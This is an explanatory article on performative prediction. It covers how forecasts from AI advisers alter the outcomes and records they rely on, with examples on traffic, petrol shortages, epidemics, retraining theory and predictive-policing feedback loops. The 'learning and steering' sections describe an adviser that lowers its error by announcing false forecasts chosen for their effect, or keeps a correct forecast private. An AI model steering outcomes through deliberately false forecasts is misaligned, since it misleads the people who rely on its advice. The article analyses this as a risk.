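# How AI advisers should reason when their own recommendations change the data they rely on

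## How can advice change the data it was based on?

Police forces, lenders, hospitals and armies make decisions with the help of AI systems that use data about the world to forecast events or recommend actions. When people act on the advice, the world changes, and the data may no longer describe it. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, a term that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that change the outcome or data they describe once people act on them.

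Traffic is a simple example. A side road takes 20 minutes and the main road 30. A navigation app measures both times correctly and sends a thousand drivers to the side road, which then takes 45 minutes. The 20-minute figure was correct for the side road before the app's advice sent the extra drivers there. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a crowd driving home from a concert. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) reports that researchers have observed this "overreaction" in real road networks where drivers use routing apps.

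The app is an *adviser*, an AI system whose forecasts or recommendations inform someone else's decision. A *forecast* states what will happen or how probable it is ("the side road will take 20 minutes"), while a *recommendation* names an action ("take the side road"). A decision rule turns a forecast into a choice of action. In the simplest rule that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes, the decision-maker acts whenever the forecast exceeds a fixed threshold. Drivers follow the rule of taking the road with the shorter forecast time, so a forecast alone can move a thousand cars as surely as a recommendation can. A *feedback loop* is the cycle in which advice shapes actions, actions shape data, and the data shape later advice.

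### Four routes from advice back to data

Acting on advice can spoil an adviser's inputs by four different routes, and one system may suffer from several of them together.

**The outcome changes.** Some school districts in the United States forecast which pupils are unlikely to graduate, and their schools then give those pupils extra help. If the help works, those pupils graduate, and the forecast turns out to be wrong because the schools acted on it. Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more because a model predicts default, and the higher payments then cause the default.

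**The record covers only the cases that someone acted on.** A firm that hires on a model's advice learns how well its recruits do the job, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Statisticians call outcomes that are observed only for selected cases *selective labels*. If the model wrongly marks down everyone from a certain college, and the firm therefore hires nobody from there, no later record contradicts the mistake. The advice determines whose ability the firm can observe but, unlike tutoring, doesn't change anyone's ability.

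**People change the features that the adviser measures.** Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books in the home to predict students' success. Books were associated with success because they were a sign that a household valued learning, but books bought to raise the model's prediction aren't a sign of that. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Performative prediction is a broader idea because it also covers people who aren't trying to manipulate anything, such as the drivers on the side road.

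**Advice can enter the record as if it were an independent observation.** In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 people to sort excerpts from community conversations, many of them about vaccination, under a list of themes. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, which they were free to reject. The aided group mostly accepted the suggestions, which shifted the distribution of labels. They were no faster than the unaided group but felt more confident in their answers. When the researchers scored the model against labels that people had produced with its help, its measured performance rose significantly. The model hadn't changed, but the labels used to score it had moved closer to its own suggestions. Some of that shift may have improved the labels, since the themes were a matter of judgement, but the higher score is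 not evidence that it did.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) had earlier sorted the loops in automated decision-making slightly differently, using dynamical systems theory. According to Fybish and Susnjak's summary, it has separate loops for outcomes, features and training data that depend on earlier decisions, and another for sampling, in which a group that the system serves badly shrinks in the data from round to round and may vanish. It has no separate category for advice that is mistaken for an observation, perhaps because few official records contained much machine-written text in 2023. Pagan also found that a feedback loop can reduce a bias as well as entrench it, so finding a loop does not settle whether it does harm.

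### Observing and intervening

Much of this rests on the difference between observing something and interfering with it. In *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn held that an observer who draws inferences must leave the objects of study to run their course. Astronomers do this easily, because publishing an almanac does not move the planets. Publishing a prediction about people, however, gives them a new motive and so disturbs the behavior being predicted. Venn's example is the prophet Jonah, who announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, after which the people repent and the city survives. Jonah may have foreseen all of this, but for Venn the difficulty comes from announcing the prediction.

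Statisticians mark the difference with the operator do(·), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. The expression P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to have the value x. The expression P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. The two can be very different. For example, storms often follow a low barometer reading, so P(storm | reading is low) is high. But pushing the needle down doesn't affect the weather, so P(storm | do(reading is low)) is the ordinary frequency of storms.

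The navigation app confuses the same two things. Its log covers evenings when a few drivers chose the side road for their own reasons, usually because it was clear, and they averaged 20 minutes. The app needs the average time under do(send a thousand drivers down the side road), which is 45 minutes. Collecting more of the same data won't supply that figure, because a thousand drivers had never taken the side road together.

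An experimenter can also set an adviser's forecast directly. Teachers' expectations of their pupils tend to come true, either because teachers recognise talent or because they teach pupils better when they expect more of them. The two explanations are hard to separate by observation alone. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes an experiment that can separate them. The experimenter chooses a few pupils at random, convinces the teacher that they have unusual promise, and compares them with their classmates at the end of the year. Because the selection was random, a systematic gap between the groups measures the effect of the expectation. In the notation above, the experimenter has applied do(·) to the teacher's forecast. Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy is likewise whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome.

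### Two measures of accuracy

Developers usually check risk forecasts for calibration and discrimination. Forecasts have good *calibration* if events forecast at 20% happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability; in symbols, P(event | forecast = p) = p. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Forecasts can be good on one measure and poor on the other. For example, a forecaster who gives everyone the average rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. If a forecaster instead starts with the correct probabilities and halves them all, the forecasts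 are no longer calibrated but the AUC stays the same.

Calibration and AUC both compare forecasts with what happened, and what happened may depend on the advice. Suppose an adviser puts the risk of dropping out at 40% for each of 100 pupils and at 10% for each of another 100. If the school does nothing, 40 pupils in the first group and 10 in the second drop out, so calibration is perfect and the AUC is 0.70. If the school instead tutors the high-risk group and the tutoring prevents three quarters of its dropouts, 10 pupils drop out of each group. The high-risk pupils were forecast to drop out at a rate of 40% but did so at 10%, and the AUC falls to 0.50, the same as random guessing.

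Yet every forecast was right about what would have happened without the tutoring. An inspector who looked only at the two scores might well scrap the adviser, and if the tutoring then stopped, the 30 dropouts it had been preventing would happen. Selective labels cause a different problem. The hiring firm can compute both scores for its recruits, but not for the people it turned away, because it has no outcomes for them.

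### One piece of advice, and later retraining

Much of the theory describes influence as a repeating cycle of training and deployment. Developers fit a model to past data and deploy it, the data shift in response, and the developers fit the model again, which soon shifts the data again. If the navigation app were retrained on data from the evening of the 45-minute drive, it might send everyone to the main road, which would clear the side road and make the original advice look right again.

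But an adviser that never retrains can still be wrong about the case in front of it. The drivers on the side road lost their time on the first evening, before anyone had refitted anything. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, studied a mathematical model of this kind, with two identical roads and no learning at all. Each arriving driver looks at the displayed travel times, t₁ and t₂, and takes the first road with probability

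e^(−βt₁) / (e^(−βt₁) + e^(−βt₂)),

where β sets how strongly drivers respond to a difference. At β = 1, the value in the paper, a road that looks quicker by the time it takes to drive it empty attracts about 73% of the traffic. The displayed times are out of date by some fixed delay. While the delay lasts, drivers keep filling the road that used to be quicker, and when the display catches up they swing over to the other one. If the delay is short, these swings die away. Beyond a critical delay they grow until both roads jam, at volumes of traffic that the same roads would carry freely if the display were current.

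Two remedies helped in the model, and neither involved measuring the traffic more accurately. One was to display times averaged over a longer period, although this made matters worse when the information was nearly up to date. The other was to withhold the times from some drivers.

AI output can also influence later AI output through written records, without any retraining. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) took the records of 300 hospital admissions from before the era of language models. They had one model add a possible diagnosis to a note, one that appeared nowhere in the record, and had other models summarise the patient's stay. The main model under test repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it commonly accompanied the patient's illness, and in 16.1% when it did not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries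 nearly always presented the diagnosis as only a possibility, and the standard quality scores showed no detectable change.

A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases thought only 14 of the additions were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician rated five of them as likely to lead to needless tests or a change in the patient's care. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment does not measure how often real AI-written notes contain them. It does show that an error can pass from one model's output to another's without either model changing.

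Retraining spreads the influence of advice to people who never received it. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes how, in languages with little text online, well-meaning volunteers publish machine translations whose mistakes they cannot recognise, and developers later collect those pages to train new models. In medicine, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns that AI-written notes that leave out signs of disease can teach later models to treat the absence of those signs as normal. Keeping such text out of the training data would protect later models, but drivers using a forecast tonight would still need it to account for how they respond to it.

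### An old dispute

Social scientists worried about this long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with authority and reach would set off activity that invalidated it. The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton called a forecast that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy". Social scientists have disputed ever since whether a public prediction of social events can be correct. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued in 1954 that a correct public forecast can exist, but *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that a statistically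 correct one may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) adds the practical objection to the 1954 argument that forecasters must know how far people will believe a forecast in order to find the correct one.

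## Can a forecast that changes the outcome still be correct?

The 1954 argument that a public forecast can be correct depends on what "correct" means when the forecast has an influence. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define it with the do-operator. A forecast F of an outcome Y is correct if

F = P(Y | do(F)).

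The right-hand side is the probability distribution of Y when someone announces F. Because the announcement helps cause the outcome, a different announcement would have to match a different outcome.

If Y is an event that either happens or doesn't, the forecast is a single probability, θ. The *reaction function* R gives the probability of the event for each θ an adviser might announce, and θ is correct if R(θ) = θ. Such a forecast is *self-consistent* because it is still right after people hear it and act on it.

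Suppose drivers in a town worry about petrol running out. If the adviser announces that there is no risk of a shortage this week, the chance of one is 20%, since a delivery may fail. If it announces that a shortage is certain, drivers rush to fill their tanks and the chance rises to 70%. Assuming the chance rises linearly with the announced probability θ, it is R(θ) = 0.2 + 0.5θ. A forecast of 20% would then be wrong, because announcing it raises the chance to 30%. The only correct forecast is 40%, since announcing it makes the chance exactly 40%.

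### Why a continuous response is enough

The petrol example has a self-consistent forecast because its reaction function R has no jumps. The forecast θ and the resulting probability R(θ) both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference R(θ) − θ is zero or higher at θ = 0 and zero or lower at θ = 1. Because R is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some θ in that range, and that forecast is self-consistent.

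Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, made the argument for market prices. Simon made it for elections, in which a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which can handle many quantities at once. It guarantees that a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. Votes don't vary continuously because they come in whole numbers, but in a large electorate where opinion shifts a few voters at a time, the discrepancy is only a rounding error.

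The proof does not provide a way to find the right number to announce, and that number changes with public trust, as Palacio-Vera objected. If half the drivers in the town ignored the adviser, the response might flatten to 0.2 + 0.25θ, and the self-consistent forecast would fall from 40% to about 27%. An adviser that kept announcing 40% would then see shortages in only 30% of weeks.

Researchers also disagree about how often a correct forecast exists. Grunberg (1986) argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative. But the failures Jordan found can arise whenever the public prediction uses more than a very narrow class of data.

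### An epidemic forecast with no correct value

Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from Covid-19 in which no forecast is correct. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of an outbreak exceeds 0.5. An outbreak never occurs with distancing and always occurs without it. If the adviser announces 0.9, officials act and the probability becomes 0. If it announces 0.3, they don't act and the probability is 1. The reaction function R(θ) equals 1 for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0 above that, so it never meets the line R(θ) = θ, where the forecast would match the resulting probability. Even perfect knowledge of the disease and the officials would not let the adviser announce a correct number. It could still give a correct forecast for each action officials might take, with a probability of 0 under distancing and 1 without it.

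The jump in the officials' response rules out a correct forecast here. If a self-defeating response changes gradually, a correct forecast can still exist. Suppose that nobody knows the officials' exact threshold, and that the chance they act rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.4 to 1 at a forecast of 0.6. The probability of an outbreak then falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the same range, so announcing 0.5 makes the probability 0.5 and the forecast is correct. But it leaves the population with an even chance of an outbreak that announcing 0.6 would have prevented.

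Outcomes often jump at a particular forecast value, since many institutions act when a forecast crosses a cut-off. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from Wisconsin, where schools step in to help pupils whose forecasts fall below a cut-off, that pupils' likelihood of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

### Stable models and optimal models

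In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues extended the problem from a single announcement to a trained model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The reaction function becomes a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases' features and outcomes after the model is deployed. The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, so it doesn't cover cases where people remember earlier forecasts and learn to distrust them.

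A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. A deployed model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the deployed model has produced. Developers make the same comparison when they retrain, testing different candidates on the same data, so retraining leaves a stable model unchanged.

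The petrol adviser is about the simplest case. It has no information that distinguishes one week from another, so its only parameter is θ, the number it announces. Let y be 1 in a week with a shortage and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be the squared error, (y − θ)². The best-fitting θ for a set of weeks is then the fraction that had shortages, so the stable model is the self-consistent forecast, 0.4.

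Developers can reach a forecast of 0.4 without knowing the reaction function. Suppose they begin by announcing a certain shortage, θ = 1. Shortages then occur in 70% of weeks, and refitting to those weeks gives 0.7. Announcing 0.7 leads to 0.55, and the next two rounds give 0.475 and 0.4375. Each round halves the distance from 0.4.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

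ε < γ/β.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution may move by at most εd, measured by the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it travels. In the petrol example, raising the forecast by 0.1 moves 0.05 of probability from y = 0 to y = 1, so ε is 0.5.

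The other two symbols describe the loss. *Strong convexity*, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. It ensures that every set of data has one best model. *Smoothness*, β, is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when either the parameters or the data change. For the squared error, the slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − y). It changes by 2 for each unit change in either θ or y, so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. The petrol example meets the condition, since 0.5 is less than 1.

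The condition works because it limits how far apart two models can be after a round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, they produce data at most εd apart, so the slope of the average loss differs between the two sets of data by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two new best fits are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings any two starting points closer together, and they all end up at the same model. For the petrol adviser, εβ/γ is 0.5, which is the halving in the sequence above. The theorem guarantees that a forecast starting at 1 comes within 0.01 of the stable forecast after nine rounds, though it actually takes six.

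Without the condition, retraining can go on forever, even when a correct forecast exists. In the epidemic example, a forecast of 1 prevents the outbreak, so refitting gives 0. The outbreak then happens, and refitting gives 1 again. The version with an uncertain threshold has a self-consistent forecast at 0.5, but its sensitivity is 5. Starting from 0.51, retraining gives 0.45, 0.75, and 0, then alternates between 1 and 0.

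Even when a model's influence on the outcome is weak, retraining may not converge if the loss lacks curvature. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) give the example of a linear loss, βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y that always equals εθ. The stable point is 0. But when θ is positive, the loss on the resulting data is lowest at −1, and when θ is negative, it is lowest at 1, so retraining flips between the extremes however small ε is. These counterexamples hold under the 2020 paper's definition of sensitivity. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) used a slightly different assumption about how the model changes the data distribution, and proved convergence for some losses that aren't convex in the model's parameters, which is typical of neural network losses.

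When influence is strong, a cleverer method than retraining could still find the stable model, at least if the forecast is a single number and the response to it is continuous. A forecaster could announce a probability, see whether the event happens more or less often than announced, and repeatedly halve the interval that contains the answer. With many parameters there is probably no such shortcut. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding even an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, even for a quadratic loss and a linear response. PPAD-complete problems always have solutions, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding them. Another example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone.

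### Learning and steering

The self-consistent petrol forecast is correct, but it doesn't have the best score. If announcing θ makes a shortage happen with probability q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − θ)² + (1 − q)θ² = (q − θ)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for announcing something other than the true probability. The second is the error that remains even when the forecaster knows q exactly. It is largest when q is one half and shrinks as q approaches zero or one.

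| Forecast announced | Chance of a shortage | Penalty for a false forecast | Remaining error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1θ, which is lowest when θ is 0, so the performatively optimal forecast is 0. That forecast is false, since shortages still happen in 20% of weeks when it is announced. It has the lowest error because telling drivers there is no risk calms them, which makes shortages rarer and therefore easier to predict.

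An adviser can lower its error by *learning*, which brings its forecast closer to the probability that holds under its influence, or by *steering*, which moves that probability to where errors are smaller. Retraining involves only learning, because it treats the latest data as given. Minimising performative risk involves both, and the score does not show how much each contributed to an improvement.

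In this town, steering happens to help drivers by reducing shortages, but a small change in the numbers would make it harmful. Suppose deliveries are less reliable and R(θ) = 0.3 + 0.5θ. The self-consistent forecast is now 0.6, and its expected squared error is again 0.24. The expected squared error of announcing θ is 0.3 − 0.1θ, which is lowest at θ = 1. An adviser that minimizes this error therefore announces a certain shortage and causes shortages in 80% of weeks, compared with 30% if it had announced 0. The epidemic example is worse. The forecast with the lowest squared error there is exactly 0.5, which is just too low to make officials act, so the outbreak always comes. A forecast of 0.51 has a slightly higher error and prevents every outbreak.

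An optimal forecast need not be so extreme. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias depends partly on a visible feature and partly on the forecast. If the feature raises the chance of heads from 50% to 60%, and each percentage point the forecast goes above 50% adds another quarter of a point, the stable forecast is about 63% heads. The optimal forecast is 70%, even though the coin then comes up heads 65% of the time, because the exaggeration makes the coin a little more predictable.

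The choice between a stable model and an optimal one matters less when influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the petrol adviser, L is 1 and the maximum distance is 0.5. The actual distance is 0.4, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is reassuring only when ε is much smaller than it is here.

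Kehrenberg and colleagues say the optimal model is typically more desirable than the stable one, because it has the lowest risk by definition, but is harder to find and certify. Developers can check stability by refitting a model to the data from its own deployment. To check optimality, they would have to know how every other model would have affected the world. The petrol example also suggests that the lowest risk is only desirable if the loss measures something people want. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that developers can choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome instead of accuracy. They are then steering the outcome deliberately, and drivers should no longer take the forecast at face value, because it was chosen for its effect on them.

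### More than one self-consistent forecast

When ε is below γ/β, there is only one stable model. A stronger response can produce several, and they can correspond to very different outcomes. Merton's rumour about the insolvent bank is an example. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the announced probability of failure is 30% or less, because depositors stay calm. If the announced probability is 70% or more, depositors run and the chance of failure is 95%. Between those points, the chance of failure rises linearly.

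Three forecasts are then self-consistent: 5%, 50% and 95%. Retraining moves the forecast away from 50%, so one that starts at 51% climbs to 95% in five rounds, and one that starts at 49% falls to 5% just as fast. The 5% and 95% forecasts are both perfectly calibrated and have the same expected squared error, 0.0475, so the accuracy figures don't distinguish a town with a sound bank from a town with a ruined one.

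Palacio-Vera relates such cases to how people respond to one another. In that model, "trackers" do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. If everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends on what people expect, so a forecaster who doesn't publish a forecast may have no definite outcome to predict. A public forecast that everyone believes can still be correct, because it creates the expectation that fulfils it. Palacio-Vera adds that a forecaster who knew exactly how much people would believe an announcement could publish a false forecast while keeping a correct one private. The petrol adviser does this if it announces 0 knowing that the real figure is 20%.

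### Finding a forecast when the response has jumps

The 1954 proofs and the 2020 theorem both assume that small changes in a forecast have small effects. Perdomo (2025) removed that assumption by letting the adviser choose its forecasts partly at random. For each case in a series, the method uses the errors on earlier, similar cases with similar forecasts to pick a new forecast at which those errors balance. After n cases, it keeps all n forecasting rules it has used and picks one at random for each new case. The average error, both overall and in each group the developers chose to check, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Finding such a rule takes about as much data and computing as ordinary training.

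The result assumes that outcomes are bounded and that a forecast affects only the outcome of the case it concerns, not the features. The second assumption fits a school that tutors one pupil better than it fits a navigation app, where one driver's forecast alters another driver's journey.

It also relies on a weaker sense of "correct". In Perdomo's example, an event happens one percentage point more often than announced when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less often when the forecast is higher. No single forecast is self-consistent. An adviser that alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, and no check that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike can detect the mismatch. In the epidemic example, the adviser would announce 50% half the time and 50.1% the rest. Outbreaks would occur half the time, in line with the average forecast. But every announcement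 of 50% would precede an outbreak and every announcement of 50.1% would prevent one, so an official would learn little from either number about what was coming.

Perdomo used the one-point example to show how poor a well-calibrated forecast can be. The alternating adviser passes its checks, yet its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible for any forecast in the example. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01, because the event then almost never or almost always happens.

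Farina and Perdomo extended the approach to models that influence features as well as outcomes, in any way. They proved that if developers update a model by a standard online method, such as gradient descent on a convex loss, and then pick at random among all the versions they deployed, the mixture is approximately stable. This means that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data that the whole series produced. The hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues doesn't apply here because it concerns a single stable model. The epidemic adviser can achieve a similar effect by refitting after each round to its entire history instead of just the latest outcome. Its forecasts then go 1, 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half, but outbreaks still occur in about every other round.

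### What retraining picks up and what influence costs

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asked what a model learns when most of its data reflect its own influence. In the basic version, the average outcome for a case x is s(x) + b·h(x), where h(x) is the deployed prediction, b is the strength of the feedback, and s(x) is the *stable signal*, which doesn't depend on the model. On a video site, the stable signal might be a video's quality, while the feedback comes from the site promoting whatever it predicts people will watch. The petrol example has this form, with s = 0.2 and b = 0.5, so retraining leads to a prediction of s/(1 − b), or 0.4.

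If b is 1 or more, plain retraining doesn't converge. Hardt showed that with a penalty δ on large predictions, retraining converges to s(x)/(1 + δ − b) whenever the size of b is below 1 + δ. If feedback is equally strong everywhere, every video's prediction is its quality times the same constant, so the ranking is right even when the model's influence is far larger than the signal, but the levels are wrong. With δ = 1, the petrol adviser's forecast would settle at about 13%, while shortages would happen in 27% of weeks. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In Hardt's linear model, developers can undo the distortion by using three successive forecasts to calculate the feedback. The unpenalised sequence 1, 0.7, 0.55 has steps of −0.3 and −0.15, so b = −0.15/−0.3 = 0.5. The signal is then 0.7 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.2,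 and the developers can calculate the final forecast directly as 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

All this assumes unlimited data in each round. The calculation from three forecasts also works only if the response stays the same over time, and the ranking is sure to be correct only if feedback is equally strong for every case. Hardt's extension to unequal feedback shows how the ranking can fail. A video with a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 0.5 settles at 0.4, while a better video with a signal of 0.25 and feedback of 0.1 settles at about 0.28. The worse video ranks higher because its audience responds more to promotion.

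Developers train models on finite samples, which become less informative when forecasts influence the people in them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how much worse a model can do on a whole population than on its training sample when forecasts have altered some of that sample. The limits assume a strongly convex and smooth loss and a population that responds without jumps. They grow with the share of people in the sample who responded, and can grow exponentially with repeated retraining. A larger sample does not bring the limits down to zero unless the share who respond also shrinks towards zero. In the worst case, people in the sample fulfil the forecasts while everyone else defies them, so the model looks accurate on the sample but predicts badly for the rest of the population.

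Rodemann and colleagues illustrated this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). Records of past forecasts are usually unavailable, so the researchers treated those changes as if a job centre's forecasts had caused them. Under that assumption, with 95% confidence, the model's logarithmic loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by no more than 0.30. For comparison, guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of the 0.30 margin, and the 3% who changed account for the other 0.29.

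These figures are upper limits on the error, so they show how much less a job centre could guarantee, but its actual error might be far smaller. The practical advice that follows is to forecast for people outside the sample with the first model, which was fitted before any forecast had altered the sample. The later data can then be used to estimate how many people respond.

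## Why can predictive policing mistake its own patrols for crime?

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next, and police forces use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. The records combine incidents that residents report, for example by calling the emergency number, with incidents that officers come across on patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls these *reported incidents* and *discovered incidents*. Officers can only discover incidents where they go, so the number of discovered incidents depends on patrols as well as on crime. Software that treats this number as a measure of crime may send patrols to an area because patrols went there before.

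Much of the research concerns PredPol, an American system that divides a city into boxes 500 feet square. It estimates the crime rate in each box at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the box's constant background rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier incidents recorded there. Each incident raises the estimate by θω, and the increase then fades at rate ω. The formula comes from the study of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It has no term for patrols, so an incident recorded only because an officer was nearby raises the estimate as much as any other.

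### One officer, two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer who visits either area A or area B each day. They represented the software's records as an urn with a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. The share of red balls is therefore the software's estimate of A's share of the crime. Every morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise, the urn doesn't change. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

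Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either area. The correct estimate is then one half, but nothing moves the urn toward it. If 70% of the balls are red, the officer goes to A on 70% of days, so on average 70% of the new balls are red too. Chance moves the share of red up or down in the early days, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills, and the share eventually settles. The final share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, this distribution is uniform, so a final estimate near 5% is as likely as one near 50%. Starting with more balls reduces the effect of chance and keeps the share close to its starting value. If the urn starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the share of red will almost certainly end up between about 59% and 65%, even though the two areas have the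 same amount of crime.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should receive 52.4% of the patrols. From an even start, 11 of every 21 new balls are black, which raises the share of black balls in the urn. The officer then goes to B more often, and the share of black among the new balls rises further. Whatever the mix in the urn, the share of black is on average higher among the new balls than among the old ones. Ensign and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the process ends with every patrol going to B.

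That result describes the limit, which the urn approaches extremely slowly when the rates are so close. The number of black balls grows roughly as the number of red balls to the power 1.1. An urn that started with one of each would hold about four million black balls by the time it held a million red ones. By then, after more than 100,000 years of daily visits, B would be receiving 80% of the patrols.

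Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more and when the model trains on a shorter period of data. PredPol uses only a limited window of recent data, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of vanishing every day. They used estimates of daily drug offences in Oakland, California, which were 3.69 in the area with the most incidents in police records and 2.82 in the area with the next most. Based on its share of these offences, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in simulations of 1,000 days it ended up with all of them.

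### What residents' reports can cure

Residents of both areas can call the police wherever the officer happens to be, so their reports pull the urn back towards the truth. How far depends on the weight of reported incidents in the data, w_r, compared with that of discovered incidents, w_d. If residents report crime and officers discover it in proportion to the true rates, A's long-run share of patrols is

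x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ],

where s is A's true share of crime. The quantity κ is the weighted total of reports from both areas divided by the weighted gap between their discovery rates. The table gives some values.

| Crime rates in A and B | A's true share of crime | A's patrols, discovered incidents only | A's patrols, 90% weight on discovered | A's patrols, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
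| 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 0% | 37.6% | 46.4% |
| 10% and 20% | 33.3% | 0% | 8.9% | 26.8% |

With equal weights and similar areas, the error is about one percentage point, which few police forces would notice. It grows as the areas differ more. As Ensign and colleagues point out, forecasts are useful in those cases, since police don't need software to divide patrols between two areas with the same crime rate. The fix also depends on accurate reports. If the residents of A call the police half as often as those of B, the reports move the urn towards the wrong proportions.

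### Discounting what patrols were bound to find

Ensign and colleagues correct the data and leave the forecasting software unchanged. After the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball from the urn and adds a ball for the incident only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. An incident found in an area that receives 90% of the patrols therefore has a 10% chance of being counted, and an incident found in the other area has a 90% chance.

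Suppose that over 1,000 days the officer visits A 900 times and B 100 times, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to each. The raw record has 90 incidents from A and 10 from B. After the correction, about nine remain from each, which matches the equal crime rates. But this discards about 82 of the 100 incidents. The police could keep them all by weighting each one by the inverse of the chance that a patrol would be there, a method that survey statisticians call Horvitz-Thompson estimation. Reported incidents don't need this discount. In the version for mixed data, reports from the area without a patrol count in full, while reports and discoveries in the patrolled area share the weight.

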